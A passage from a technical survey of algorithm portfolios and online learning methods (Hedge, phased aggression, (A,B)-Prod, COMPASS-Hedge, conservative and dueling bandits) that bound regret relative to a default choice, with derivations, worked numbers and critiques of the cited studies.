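Streeter and colleagues therefore also give a strategy for cases that an adversary may have chosen. On a small random fraction of cases, it runs every solver and records the times. On the others, it picks a schedule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the schedule's average time on the recorded cases rises. After n cases, its expected average time exceeds that of the best fixed schedule by at most

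2c* (2 ln N / n)^(1/3)

where N is the number of possible schedules, at most k^(Bk). This also limits average regret to the default. The limit shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With the same two solvers, it falls to 100 seconds per case only after about 177 million cases. Real performance may be much better than this worst case, but the formula gives an operator with a few thousand cases no useful assurance.

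The method's computing time also grows exponentially with the number of solvers. Streeter and Golovin, in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, replaced the method with an online version of the greedy rule. The online version's average time on any sequence of cases approaches at most four times that of the best schedule. This guarantee is weaker relative to the default, because four times the best schedule's time can be well above the default's.

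Neither the greedy rule nor the online methods give a useful bound for an individual case. A designer who needs one can reserve a share b of the running time for the default and give the rest to the learned schedule. Every case then finishes within T_default/b, and within 1/(1 − b) times the time the schedule would take alone.

### What schedules gained on competition data

Streeter and colleagues tested the greedy rule on published results from the 2006 competition for optimal planners, which are programs that find a provably shortest plan. They used the 110 problems that at least one of six planners had solved within 30 minutes. An unsolved problem counts as 30 minutes in the averages.

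| Method | Average time | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy schedule | 358 s | 98 |
| Greedy schedule, tested on problems left out of training | 407 s | 97 |
| SATPLAN, the fastest single planner on average | 507 s | 83 |
| Maxplan, the single planner that solved most | 641 s | 88 |
| All six planners with equal shares | 1,244 s | 89 |

Giving the six planners equal shares of time solved one more problem than Maxplan but took more than twice as long on average as SATPLAN. Each planner runs at a sixth of its normal speed, so the schedule is guaranteed only to take no more than six times as long as any one of them would alone. The greedy schedule avoided most of this slowdown by giving long runs only to planners that had benefited from them in the data.

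Streeter and Golovin found a similar pattern in data from the 2007 SAT Competition. On industrial formulas, equal shares solved 132 within the time limit, the best single solver solved 139, and their online method solved 149. On random formulas, equal shares solved more than the best single solver, 302 to 257, because the solvers' strengths varied more. The online method solved 347.

### When solvers slow one another down

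Both studies calculated these results from the times of separate runs, without running the schedules themselves. This is fairly safe when one processor switches between programs, but modern computers can also run many solvers at once on different cores. If each solver had its own core and ran at full speed, the default would finish exactly when it would have finished alone, so running the other solvers would use more processor time but never lengthen the wait.

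Kashgarani and Kotthoff (2021), in *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, tested this by running solvers side by side. They used 39 solvers and 381 formulas from the 2018 SAT Competition on machines with 32 cores, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per run. The share of runs that timed out rose from 47% when each solver ran alone to 69% with ten running at once and 86% with 32. Each solver had its own core, but the solvers competed for shared memory and caches.

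The PAR10 score penalises timeouts, and lower is better. A portfolio of 32 parallel solvers scored 21,674, worse than the single best solver running alone, which scored 17,586. A learned selector that ran one solver scored 12,588. Ten parallel solvers scored 13,062, still worse than the selector, on the generous assumption that someone knew which ten to run.

If competition for memory makes the default g times slower, the time-sharing bound weakens to g × T_default / b, and someone has to measure g on the machine in question. Two solvers should interfere with each other less than 32 do, though the 2021 experiment did not test pairs. Taking turns on one core avoids most of the interference, but the suspended runs still occupy memory. Streeter and colleagues also tested a version that discards a run whenever it switches solvers and later restarts it from the beginning. This version averaged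 476 seconds on the planning problems, compared with 358 for the version that keeps suspended runs.

Kashgarani and Kotthoff's later *Automatic Parallel Portfolio Selection* runs only a few solvers at once. The method predicts each solver's running time and the uncertainty of that prediction, then keeps the solvers with a reasonable chance of matching the predicted best. On real parallel runs, they report improvements of up to 19% in running time and 26% in PAR10. The method can still drop the default solver when its predicted time is poor, so a system that needs the bound has to add the default to every selection.

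### Three conditions

The time-sharing bound makes almost no assumptions about how good the learned choice is, but it makes three about the task.

The system must be able to interrupt a run. On one processor, the learned choice has to pause so that the default gets its turns, and stop when the default finishes. A program that locks the only machine until it is done can delay the default indefinitely. If runs can be stopped but not resumed, the system has to repeat work, which makes the factor worse.

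The system must also be able to check answers, unless every member of the portfolio is guaranteed to be correct. Huberman and Lukose assume procedures that always return a correct solution, and Streeter and colleagues assume that every answer is provably correct. Learned components rarely satisfy this assumption. A language model that replies within a second would beat almost any default, whether or not its reply was right, so a system that accepted the first answer would tend to return fast mistakes. With a reliable checker, the system rejects a wrong answer and the default keeps running. The checking time must come out of the learned choice's share, or it delays the default. A checker that sometimes rejects correct answers slows the system but does not break the bound, provided that the system accepts the default's answers unchecked.

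Finally, a run must have no effect on the world before the system accepts its answer. The system discards the losing program's work, which is harmless only if that work was pure computation. For example, two programs can safely search for a route at the same time, but not if each also books the flights. Even one unwanted action by the learned choice can cause a loss that the default's later answer does not undo.

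Proof search in a formal language meets all three conditions. A learned prover and a conventional one can run side by side, a small trusted program can check any finished proof, and a failed attempt changes nothing. Writing code also meets them if a checker can verify the program against its whole specification and the candidate runs in isolation. An ordinary test suite is weaker, because code can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. If tests are the only check, the bound limits how long the system takes to produce code that passes them, but not the harm from accepting a faulty program.

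Open-ended questions usually fail the second condition, since nobody has a quick and reliable check for medical advice or a summary of a long report. Driving a car, trading shares and controlling a robot fail the third, because only one action can happen at a time and the result may be permanent. An agent that edits files can meet the third condition by working on a fully isolated copy, but an agent that messages customers cannot take the messages back if the default finishes first.

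## From 2007: near-constant regret to the default when every loss is seen

A fund manager cannot invest the same money in both the default portfolio and the learned choice, then keep the better result. But the manager can work out from the day's prices what every other portfolio would have earned. With this full feedback, a system can limit its total regret to the default over many rounds, even though it acts on only one choice per round. This is harder when the only feedback is the loss of the choice it used.

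### The experts problem and Hedge

Researchers call this setting the experts problem, and the "experts" are the portfolio's members. In each of T rounds, the system gives each of the N members a probability and uses these probabilities to pick one at random. The losses lie between 0 and 1, and an adversary may have chosen them.

The best-known method is Hedge, also called exponential weights. It starts every member with a weight of 1 and, after each round, multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that member's loss and η is a learning rate. It picks each member with probability equal to its share of the total weight.

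In each round, the total weight shrinks at least by the factor exp(−η × expected loss + η²/8), according to a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. The total starts at N and cannot end below the final weight of the best member, which is e^(−η × its total loss). Comparing the two gives

Hedge's expected total ≤ best member's total + ln N / η + ηT/8

With the best choice of η, the last two terms add up to √(T ln N / 2), which is about 59 for two members and 10,000 rounds. No method can guarantee regret to the best member that grows more slowly than √(T ln N).

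Since the default is in the portfolio, Hedge's total loss is also at most 59 more than the default's. That is small compared with 10,000 rounds, but an operator who already has a good default may not want to lose an extra 59 without gaining anything.

*Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008, first presented in 2007) gives a simple case where this happens. In each round one member loses 0 and the other loses 1, and they swap every round, so each loses 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Hedge starts each pair of rounds with equal weights, then moves some weight to the member that lost 0 in the first round, and that member loses 1 in the second. With η set as above, Hedge loses about 0.006 more per pair than either member, or 29 more over the 10,000 rounds. Choosing between the members by tossing a coin would do better on average.

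### Why Hedge cannot avoid this

Hedge is what Even-Dar and colleagues call a difference algorithm. With two members and losses of 0 or 1, these algorithms set their probabilities using only the difference between the members' total losses so far. For any such algorithm, the regret to the best member multiplied by the regret to the average of the two is at least of order T in the worst case.

Suppose one member always does better, and the algorithm needs ρ rounds to raise that member's probability from at most 1/2 to 2/3. It loses at least 1/3 in each of those rounds, so its regret to the best is at least ρ/3. In at least one of those rounds, the probability must rise by at least 1/(6ρ). An adversary can bring the algorithm to that step and then alternate which member does better, so that the difference in their totals keeps crossing it. The algorithm then loses at least 1/(6ρ) in each pair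 of rounds, for a total of order T/ρ. Learning faster makes ρ smaller, which lowers the minimum loss in the first case but raises it in the second.

Giving the default most of the starting weight does not fix this, as Even-Dar and colleagues explain in the conference version. For its regret to the default to stay constant, Hedge would need to use a learning rate of order 1/T and start with all but about 1/T of the weight on the default. It would then learn so slowly that its regret to a better member could grow in proportion to T.

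Other algorithms can do better, but Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order √T to the best member must, in the worst case, also have regret of order √T to the average. The same holds for regret to any fixed mixture of members. Constant regret to a default therefore requires a slightly weaker guarantee against the best member than Hedge's.

### Phased aggression

Phased aggression, one of their algorithms, starts with nearly all the weight on the default and moves it to a learner only after the default has fallen behind. The default can be one member or any fixed mixture. The learner can be any algorithm with a known bound R on its regret to the best, such as Hedge.

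For two members and 10,000 rounds, R = 64 is large enough for Hedge. The algorithm first follows Hedge with probability 1/64 and the default otherwise. This phase ends when some member's total loss since the start of the phase is at least 2R = 128 lower than the default's. After each such phase, the algorithm restarts Hedge and doubles the probability of following it, until it uses Hedge alone.

Hedge can lose at most 64 more than the default in any phase. The system follows Hedge with probability 1/64 in the first phase and 1/32 in the second, so its expected loss exceeds the default's by at most 1 in the first phase and at most 2 in the second. When a phase ends, the best member is at least 128 ahead of the default and Hedge is at most 64 behind the best member, so Hedge is at least 64 ahead of the default. The system's expected loss is therefore at least 1 lower than the default's over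 the first phase, at least 2 lower over the second, and so on.

When the system enters the phase with probability 1/8, for example, it has already saved at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and can lose at most 8. The same calculation works for every phase, so total expected regret to the default never exceeds 1, however many rounds there are.

However, the system is slow to leave a poor default. Its regret to the best solver can reach about 2R in each phase, so the bound is 2R(log₂ R + 1), or 896 in this example. In general, the bound is of order √(T log N) times a factor that grows roughly as log T.

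### (A,B)-Prod

The same work introduced D-Prod, which needs no restarts. It changes each member's weight according to how much better or worse that member did than the default. Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, turned this into a method for combining any two algorithms, A and B. Here A is the learner and B is the default, which may itself change over time. (A,B)-Prod works as follows, with a learning rate η of at most 1/2:

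1. The learner starts with weight w₁ = η. The default has weight 1 − η, which never changes.
2. In round t, the system follows the learner with probability sₜ = wₜ / (wₜ + 1 − η), and otherwise follows the default.
3. It sees both losses and computes the learner's advantage, δₜ = default's loss − learner's loss.
4. It updates the learner's weight to wₜ₊₁ = wₜ (1 + ηδₜ).

Both bounds come from following the total weight Wₜ = wₜ + 1 − η, which starts at 1. The update adds ηδₜwₜ to the total. Since wₜ = sₜWₜ,

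Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ (1 + ηsₜδₜ)

The system follows the learner with probability sₜ, so sₜδₜ is also its expected saving relative to the default in that round. Let G be the sum of these savings over all T rounds, so that regret to the default is −G. Because ln(1 + x) ≤ x,

ln W_(T+1) = Σₜ ln(1 + ηsₜδₜ) ≤ ηG

**Regret to the default.** The total weight can never fall below the default's weight, 1 − η. Therefore ηG ≥ ln(1 − η), which gives

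regret to the default = −G ≤ −ln(1 − η) / η ≤ 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39

The last step holds because −ln(1 − η)/η increases with η and equals 2 ln 2 at η = 1/2. The result does not depend on T or on the quality of the learner.

**Regret to the learner.** The total weight is also at least the learner's final weight, which is η multiplied by (1 + ηδₜ) for every round. Since ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² whenever x ≥ −1/2,

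ηG ≥ ln η + η Σₜ δₜ − η² Σₜ δₜ²

Always following the learner would save Σₜ δₜ relative to the default. The system's regret to the learner is the part of this that it misses:

regret to the learner = Σₜ δₜ − G ≤ ln(1/η) / η + η Σₜ δₜ²

Sani and colleagues set η = ½ √(ln C / C), where C is an upper limit on the default's total loss, and state that regret to the learner is then at most 2√(C ln C). The derivation gives the same factor of 2 when C is at least 55. If the learner's total loss is higher than the default's, regret to the learner is at most 1.39. Otherwise both totals are at most C, so Σₜ δₜ² is at most 2C, and each of the two terms in the regret bound is at most √(C ln C).

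(A,B)-Prod does better than Hedge when members take turns doing better, because of how it multiplies weights. An advantage of 1 followed by a disadvantage of 1 leaves Hedge's probabilities unchanged, but in (A,B)-Prod the same two rounds multiply the learner's weight by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η², so a learner that is no better than the default gradually loses weight.

### What the protection costs over 10,000 rounds

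Suppose a system has two members, the default and a learned component, and runs for 10,000 rounds. With C = 10,000, η is about 0.015, so the system initially follows the learned component only about 1.5% of the time. The table compares the guarantees.

| Method | Regret to the default, at most | Regret to the better member, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0 | 10,000 |
| Hedge | 59 | 59 |
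| Phased aggression with Hedge | 1 | 896 |
| (A,B)-Prod, general formula | 1.39 | 607 |
| (A,B)-Prod, calculated for this η | 1.01 | 428 |

If the learned component loses 0.1 more than the default in each of 10,000 rounds, always using it adds 1,000 to the total loss. Hedge adds about 29 before its weight moves to the default, and (A,B)-Prod adds about 1. If the learned component instead loses 0.1 less in every round, always using it reduces the total loss by 1,000. Hedge achieves about 971 of this reduction. (A,B)-Prod achieves about 724, because it takes some 2,750 rounds to give the learned component the same probability as the default.

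The bound on regret to the learner is lower when the default is known to be good. If the default's total loss cannot exceed 100, the general formula gives a bound of 43. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that operators rarely know such a limit and provide a version that adjusts η as it runs.

These limits apply to expected totals. When the two members take turns, (A,B)-Prod's expected regret is about 0.7, but it follows the learned component in about 90 rounds chosen at random. Its actual regret has a standard deviation of about 9, so it can easily reach 10 in an unlucky run. The bound holds for the actual total if the system can blend the two choices, as an investor can by splitting money between two funds, and the blend's loss is the weighted average of the two losses.

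The operator must also decide in advance which component to protect. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) points out that the bound is asymmetric, so swapping the two components can raise regret to order √T. The protected component can be the riskier one. Sani and colleagues mainly use the method to protect a simple strategy that always follows the member with the lowest total loss so far. This strategy does very well on easy data but can fail badly on hard data, so they pair it with a cautious learner.

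*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) applies (A,B)-Prod to bidding in repeated auctions, with "always bid zero" as the default. The constant regret to that default gives the first no-regret bidding algorithm with a constant bound on "strategic robustness", a measure of how far a seller can exploit the way a bidder learns.

### How far the trade-off can go

A system that never risks any regret to the default must always match its performance, since any method that gains on some sequences must lose on others. But Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010), in *Prediction strategies without loss*, show that the regret can be far below 1. For any Z below 1/e, their algorithm has

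- regret of order √(T log(N/Z)) to the best member, and
- regret of order Z√T to the default.

They also prove that this trade-off is the best possible up to constant factors. Because Z appears inside a logarithm in the first bound, reducing regret to the default a hundredfold adds little to regret to the best. They thereby settle a question that Even-Dar and colleagues had left open, showing that regret to the default can shrink towards zero as T grows while regret to the best stays of order √(T log T).

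Their algorithm compares the learner with the default using totals in which each round counts for less as it gets older, so it is not a difference algorithm.

The constants are less favorable. For the simplest case, the theorem bounds regret to the best by 14εT and regret to the default by 2√T e^(−ε²T). Over 10,000 rounds, choosing ε so that the default bound is 1 makes the bound to the best about 3,200, far above the 607 for (A,B)-Prod. Lowering the default bound to 0.01 raises the bound to the best to about 4,400. The theorem therefore shows what is possible for large T, but (A,B)-Prod has the stronger stated guarantee at 10,000 rounds.

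### COMPASS-Hedge

The methods so far are tuned for the worst case even when the data are easy. If losses come independently from a fixed distribution and one member has an expected loss at least Δ lower than any other, Hedge with a suitable learning rate has regret of order log N / Δ, which does not grow with T. Phased aggression cannot benefit from this, because it needs R in advance and a safe value of R is of order √T.

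Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, propose COMPASS-Hedge, which estimates R as it runs. It gives three guarantees without knowing T, Δ or which kind of data it faces:

- Regret to the default is of order log² T.
- Regret to the best is of order √(T log N) log² T on adversarial data, provided that the environment does not react too strongly to the system's past choices.
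- Regret to the best is of order (log N / Δ) log² T on independent data with a single best member.

The abstract describes the regret to the default as O(1), or constant, "up to logarithmic factors", but the theorem gives log² T. For 10,000 rounds, the square of the natural logarithm is about 85 before any constant factor, so the theorem does not guarantee a smaller regret to the default than Hedge's bound of 59. An operator who only wants worst-case protection is better off with phased aggression or (A,B)-Prod.

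COMPASS-Hedge starts with a guess of 2 for R. After each round, it calculates how far Hedge has fallen behind the best member since the last restart, which it can do because every loss is revealed. If this regret is higher than the guess, the algorithm doubles the guess until it is large enough, restarts Hedge and reduces Hedge's share to 1 divided by the new guess. Otherwise, if some member has beaten the default by more than twice the guess, the algorithm restarts Hedge with about double the share, as in phased aggression.

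On easy data, Hedge's regret stays small, so the guess also stays small and the system can leave a poor default on little evidence. On hard data, the guess grows towards √T. The repeated guessing adds the logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues suggest that an update like the one in Prod might remove them, but whether any method can achieve all three guarantees without these factors remains open.

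### Tests with good and bad defaults

Hu and colleagues first tested the algorithm in a simulated two-player game with 12 possible choices and 50,000 rounds. The opponent alternated between two strategies designed to be hard for Hedge. The best strategy for the game was known, so they could vary the default from that strategy to choosing uniformly at random. They ran 40 trials for each version.

With the best default, COMPASS-Hedge kept Hedge's share low for a long time, and its regret to the default stayed near zero. With worse defaults, it moved towards Hedge and beat the default by a growing margin. Its final loss rose gradually as the default got worse.

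However, these runs did not use the algorithm from the theorem. They increased Hedge's share once the default was behind by 0.1 times the guess, while the theorem's algorithm waits until it is behind by twice the guess. The proof needs the larger threshold to ensure that Hedge is ahead of the default when its share goes up. With the smaller threshold, Hedge may still be behind, so the tests do not confirm the guarantee.

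The second test kept the original threshold and used daily returns of S&P 500 companies over 2,516 trading days from 2015 to 2024. The default was SPY, a fund that tracks the index. COMPASS-Hedge's regret to SPY rose to about 0.15 and then levelled off, while the regret of two versions of Hedge exceeded 1.0 by 2020–2021. A loss difference of 1 corresponds to 20 percentage points of return here, so regrets of 0.15 and 1.0 amount to about 3 and 20 percentage points, adding up daily returns without compounding.

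The test provides less evidence about whether COMPASS-Hedge can find something better than the default, SPY. Nvidia was the best stock, and COMPASS-Hedge and SPY both had regret of about 20.0 to 20.5 against it, compared with 21.0 to 21.5 for the versions of Hedge. COMPASS-Hedge was therefore about as far behind Nvidia as the default was, although Hu and colleagues say that it "closely tracks the best-arm benchmark". Its advantage over Hedge came from staying close to SPY.

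They also ran 500 trials with 30 randomly chosen stocks each. When the default was an equal investment in all 30, the median regret to it stayed nearly flat. When the default was each trial's best stock in hindsight, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to that stock's performance, but nobody could have chosen that default in advance.

### A limit on the total, not on each disaster

All these bounds limit the total regret over many rounds, and they assume that the loss in any one round is at most 1. If a loss of 1 stands for the destruction of a factory, even a regret bound of 1.39 allows the system to lose a factory that the default would have saved.

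The regret bound also permits a long run of failures if the system has saved enough beforehand. Suppose (A,B)-Prod uses the η from the earlier example, and the learned component beats the default by 0.1 in each of the first 5,000 rounds. The system saves about 226. If the component then breaks and loses 1 more than the default in every round, the system takes about 220 rounds to become as likely to choose the default as the component, and it eventually loses everything it saved. Total regret still satisfies the bound, but that does little for the people affected by those 220 rounds.

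When losses can range from 0 to H, every bound grows by a factor of H. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the specialist saves 9 seconds on most cases but takes 100,000 seconds on ten. Suppose (A,B)-Prod chooses between always using the default and always using the specialist, and someone later measures both solvers' times for every case. The largest difference on one case is 99,990 seconds, so the limit of 1.39 becomes about 139,000 seconds, almost 14 times the default's total.

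The expected result is less extreme but still poor. With η set for 1,000 rounds, the system uses the specialist about 4% of the time at first, and its expected regret is about 34,600 seconds. The savings on easy cases are tiny compared with the losses on hard ones, so they barely raise the specialist's weight, and even a 4% chance of a 100,000-second run adds more than 4,000 seconds to the expected running time. Stopping each specialist run after 100 seconds and then starting the default would reduce the largest possible loss on a case to 100 seconds and the limit on total regret to about 139 seconds. This helps only when a stopped run does no harm beyond the time lost.

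## From 2008: when only the chosen component's loss is seen

Phased aggression and (A,B)-Prod need the losses of both the default and the learned component after every round. A system that sees only the chosen component's loss has to use the learned component to find out how well it performs, and each trial may lose more than the default would have.

Smaller differences take more trials to detect, and those trials can lose more in total. If results vary by about 1 from round to round, the average of m trials is uncertain by about 1/√m. Detecting a difference of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of 100 trials, and 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000. If the alternative is worse, these trials lose a total of about 10 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

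### Choosing solvers with no known time limit

Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, and call each option an arm. *Algorithm Selection as a Bandit Problem with Unbounded Losses* (Gagliolo and Schmidhuber, 2008) treats solvers as the arms and running time as the loss. Most bandit algorithms need an upper limit on losses in advance, but running times can differ by several orders of magnitude between cases. If the limit is too low, the regret bound may no longer hold, and if it is too high, the algorithm can become so cautious that it performs poorly.

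Gagliolo and Schmidhuber adapt an earlier algorithm, Exp3Light, to work without this number, and prove a bound on its expected regret. The proof still assumes that a constant limit exists, even if it is unknown. The size of this limit matters in practice because the first trial of an unfamiliar solver may take the longest time possible.

The bound also depends on the arms, which here are "time allocators", rules that divide the processor among all the solvers, as in the time-sharing schemes of the 1990s. The algorithm picks one allocator for each case, and the bound limits its regret relative to the best allocator in the set. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber acknowledge that this gives no information about performance relative to the best solver. An operator can obtain a bound relative to the default by including an allocator that gives the default the whole processor. If every other allocator gives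 the default at least a share b, no case takes longer than T_default/b, so a limit on the default's running time also limits every loss.

### Lattimore's frontier

With full feedback, a system can have constant regret to the default and regret of order √(T log T) to a better member. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proves that this is impossible with partial feedback. If the worst-case regret to one of K arms is at most B over n rounds, the worst-case regret to some other arm is at least of order nK/B.

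The proof is easiest to follow with two arms, a default and an alternative. Their rewards have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and higher rewards are better. Suppose a method guarantees regret of at most B to the default and at most R to the alternative, where B ≤ R ≤ n/8. Let ε = 4R/n, and consider two situations:

1. The alternative's average reward is ε lower than the default's, so each trial of it loses ε.
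2. The alternative's average reward is ε higher. To keep its regret within R, the method can use the default in at most R/ε = n/4 rounds, so it must use the alternative in at least 3n/4.

The default gives the same rewards in both situations, so only trials of the alternative can tell them apart. Let m be the expected number of trials in the first situation. These trials lose εm, which cannot exceed B, so m is at most n/4. A standard inequality from information theory shows that the expected number of trials in the second situation is at most m + nε√m. Since this number must be at least 3n/4, nε√m is at least n/2, which means that m is at least 1/(4ε²). In the first situation, the method therefore loses at least

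εm ≥ 1/(4ε) = n/(16R)

It follows that B × R ≥ n/16. (Lattimore's proof has 8 instead of 16, because one step leaves out a square.) The table applies this result to a million rounds.

| Regret to the default, at most | Regret to the alternative, at least |
|---|---|
| 250 | 250 |
| 100 | 625 |
| 10 | 6,250 |
| 1 | 62,500 |

With full feedback, (A,B)-Prod guarantees regret of at most 1.39 to the default and about 7,400 to the alternative over the same number of rounds. With partial feedback, an algorithm that guarantees at most 1.39 to the default can guarantee no better than 45,000 to the alternative. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, they are less noisy and this minimum is about a quarter as high, which is still more than 7,400. The difference grows with time, because the minimum is proportional to n when B is constant. A system with constant regret to the default can therefore miss a fixed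 fraction of what it could have gained from a better alternative.

Lattimore also gives an algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, that matches the frontier up to a constant factor. It ranks arms by optimistic estimates of their rewards but subtracts more from the estimates of less favoured arms. The proven factor is 252, too large for useful guarantees over most practical numbers of rounds. A version of the standard algorithm Exp3 that gives the default extra starting weight has more practical constants. Over a million rounds, with any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, it guarantees regret of at most 1,000 to the default and about 9,100 to the alternative. Reducing the first limit to 100 raises the second to about 267,000.

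### Conservative bandits

Many operators can accept a small percentage loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. If μ₀ is the default's average reward and μ(s) is the average reward of the arm used in round s, the requirement is

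μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t  for every round t

where α is the share that the company can afford to lose.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the arm that looks best on an optimistic estimate. It then checks whether using that arm could break the requirement, by computing

budget = pessimistic total for all earlier rounds + pessimistic estimate for the proposed arm − (1 − α) μ₀ t

The pessimistic estimate for each arm is the lower end of its confidence interval, except for the default, where it is the known average. The algorithm uses the proposed arm if the budget is zero or more, and the default otherwise.

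Suppose α = 0.1, the default's average reward is 0.5, and the pessimistic estimate for the alternative is zero. Each use of the default adds 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the budget, and each trial of the alternative subtracts 0.45, so nine uses of the default add enough for one trial. The first trial is in round 10, when the total reward from the nine earlier rounds is 4.5 and the requirement is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. The next is in round 20, so the algorithm can try the alternative in one round out of ten.

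The estimate improves with more data. Suppose the alternative's observed average stays at 0.6 and all the confidence intervals hold with probability 99%. Under the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two interval formulas, the pessimistic estimate stays at zero for about the first 100 trials of the alternative, which take about 1,000 rounds. The estimate then starts to rise. Because the algorithm revalues all earlier trials at the new estimate, it can try the alternative more often. After about 2,300 rounds, about 1,590 of which use the default, it can use the alternative every time.

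In this idealised run, the regret to the alternative is 1,590 × 0.1 = 159. The theorem's formula gives about 7,700 for 10,000 rounds, although always using the default would lose only 1,000. The formula is therefore a better guide to how regret grows than to its size in a run of this length. For K alternatives, the requirement increases the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm by at most order K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors. A simpler method, which uses only the default until it can explore without restriction and still meet the requirement, instead multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case.

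### Why this does not contradict the frontier

The conservative requirement allows the total shortfall to grow with time. With α = 0.1 and a default reward of 0.5 per round, the system may be 50 behind the default after 1,000 rounds and 500 behind after 10,000. In Lattimore's result, the added regret nK/B is large only when B is small. Substituting the allowance B = αμ₀n gives K/(αμ₀), the same added regret that Wu and colleagues found.

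To keep the shortfall below a constant c, the operator must set α = c/(μ₀n). The added regret is then Kn/c, which is proportional to the number of rounds, as Lattimore's result requires. With c = 1 and a default reward of 0.5, the budget would allow only about two trials in the whole run if the pessimistic estimate stayed at zero.

### What the budget test assumes

The test relies on a limit to how bad a trial can be. Rewards here cannot be negative, so zero is a safe pessimistic estimate. Running times have no such limit unless the operator sets one. In the earlier example, where the default takes 10 seconds per case, α = 0.1 allows an average of 1 extra second per case. If the system stops the specialist after 10 seconds and then runs the default, a trial adds at most 10 seconds, so the system can run one trial in every ten cases. Without a cutoff, a single trial could exceed the allowance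 built up over any number of earlier cases.

Conservative UCB guarantees, with a chosen probability, that average rewards meet the requirement, but random noise can still push actual revenue below 90%. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) imposes the requirement on the rewards the system actually receives. For simplicity, it assumes the default always gives the same known reward.

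Conservative UCB also assumes that each arm's average reward stays the same. If an adversary can choose the alternatives' rewards, Wu and colleagues use a stricter test that counts the rewards received so far and assumes zero for the next trial. This still enforces the requirement as long as the default's reward is fixed and known, but the proven bound on lost reward is much higher. With two alternatives, α = 0.1, a default reward of 0.5 and 99% confidence, the added term for 10,000 rounds is about 16 million, so the bound gives no useful assurance that the system will learn. Wu and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm or a better proof could reduce this term.

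A learned selector also needs to use each case's features. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to rewards that are a linear function of these features. It assumes the default's expected reward is known in every round, which may be reasonable for a company with extensive records of its current strategy.

### A default that explores

Lattimore's proof depends on the default being a single arm, because using it then reveals nothing about the other arms. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, study defaults that choose at random among all the actions. If the default gives each action a probability of at least δ, their algorithm has expected regret of at most 1 relative to the default and of order √T/δ relative to the best action, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds even if an adversary chooses the losses.

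The algorithm adapts phased aggression to partial feedback. After each round, it divides the observed loss by the probability of the action it took, and records zero for every other action. For example, if an action with probability 0.1 loses 0.5, the algorithm records a loss of 5. These estimates are correct on average, but they can become very large for actions with tiny probabilities. Until the last phase, the algorithm sometimes follows the default, which keeps every action's probability high enough to prevent this. It can then use the estimates to decide when to rely more on the learner, as it would with full feedback.

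A small δ makes the guarantee weak. With two actions, δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the limits for all the phases add up to a regret bound of about 330,000 against the best action. Some dependence on δ is unavoidable, because Müller and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is at least of order √(T/δ).

An operator with an ordinary default could satisfy the condition by adding random exploration, but the guarantee would then apply to the mixture, not the original default. Suppose the mixture uses the default 90% of the time and, the other 10%, an alternative that always loses 1 more per round than the default. Over 10,000 rounds, the mixture loses 1,000 more than the default, and the algorithm may lose just as much without breaking its guarantee.

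The condition is more natural in games, where a good strategy often has to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy plays each action a third of the time. Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm on Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, for 1,000 rounds, and repeated each experiment only five times. They removed the actions that the safe strategy never uses, which gave δ = 1/3. The algorithm did not lose money to either the safe strategy or a standard learning algorithm. It also learned to exploit two weak opponents almost as well as the standard algorithm did, without that algorithm's early losses. Against a third opponent, which played the safe strategy about 80% of the time, it did only slightly better than the safe strategy.

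Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, obtain a bound that grows only with log T against any opponent, without a default that explores. The bound applies when the game has a strict equilibrium in which each player uses one action. They measure losses relative to the reward that the best single action can guarantee against a perfect opponent. This is a weaker standard than regret to a default, because a fixed action may earn much more than it guarantees when the opponent plays badly, and the learner need not match the extra.

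### When feedback is a comparison

Some systems never observe a numerical reward, even for the option they use. A service might show a user two answers from language models and record only which one the user prefers. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, study how to protect a default in this setting. They assume that each option x has a hidden utility f(x), and that

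probability that a user prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + e^(f(y) − f(x)))

Adding 10 to every utility leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the system cannot learn the absolute value of the default or any alternative from comparisons. The budget test from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* needs a lower bound on the total value of the options used so far. With comparisons, this bound may stay far too low no matter how much data arrives, so the system keeps choosing the default. Deb and colleagues give an example where its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though it knows the default's utilities exactly.

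They therefore give each option a score equal to its probability of beating the best available option. The best option scores 1/2, and the others score lower. The total score of the better option in each pair must stay above (1 − α) times the default's total score. If the data show that a pair's average utility is at most c below the best option's, then the better of the two scores at least 1/2 − c/4. The system can compute c from comparisons alone.

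Suppose α = 0.1 and the default's score is 0.4, so the requirement is 0.36 per round. A pair with c = 1 has a guaranteed score of 0.25, which is 0.11 below the requirement, while each fallback scores 0.04 above it. Three fallbacks are therefore enough to make up for one such pair. When c is 0.56 or less, the pair's guaranteed score meets the requirement without any fallbacks.

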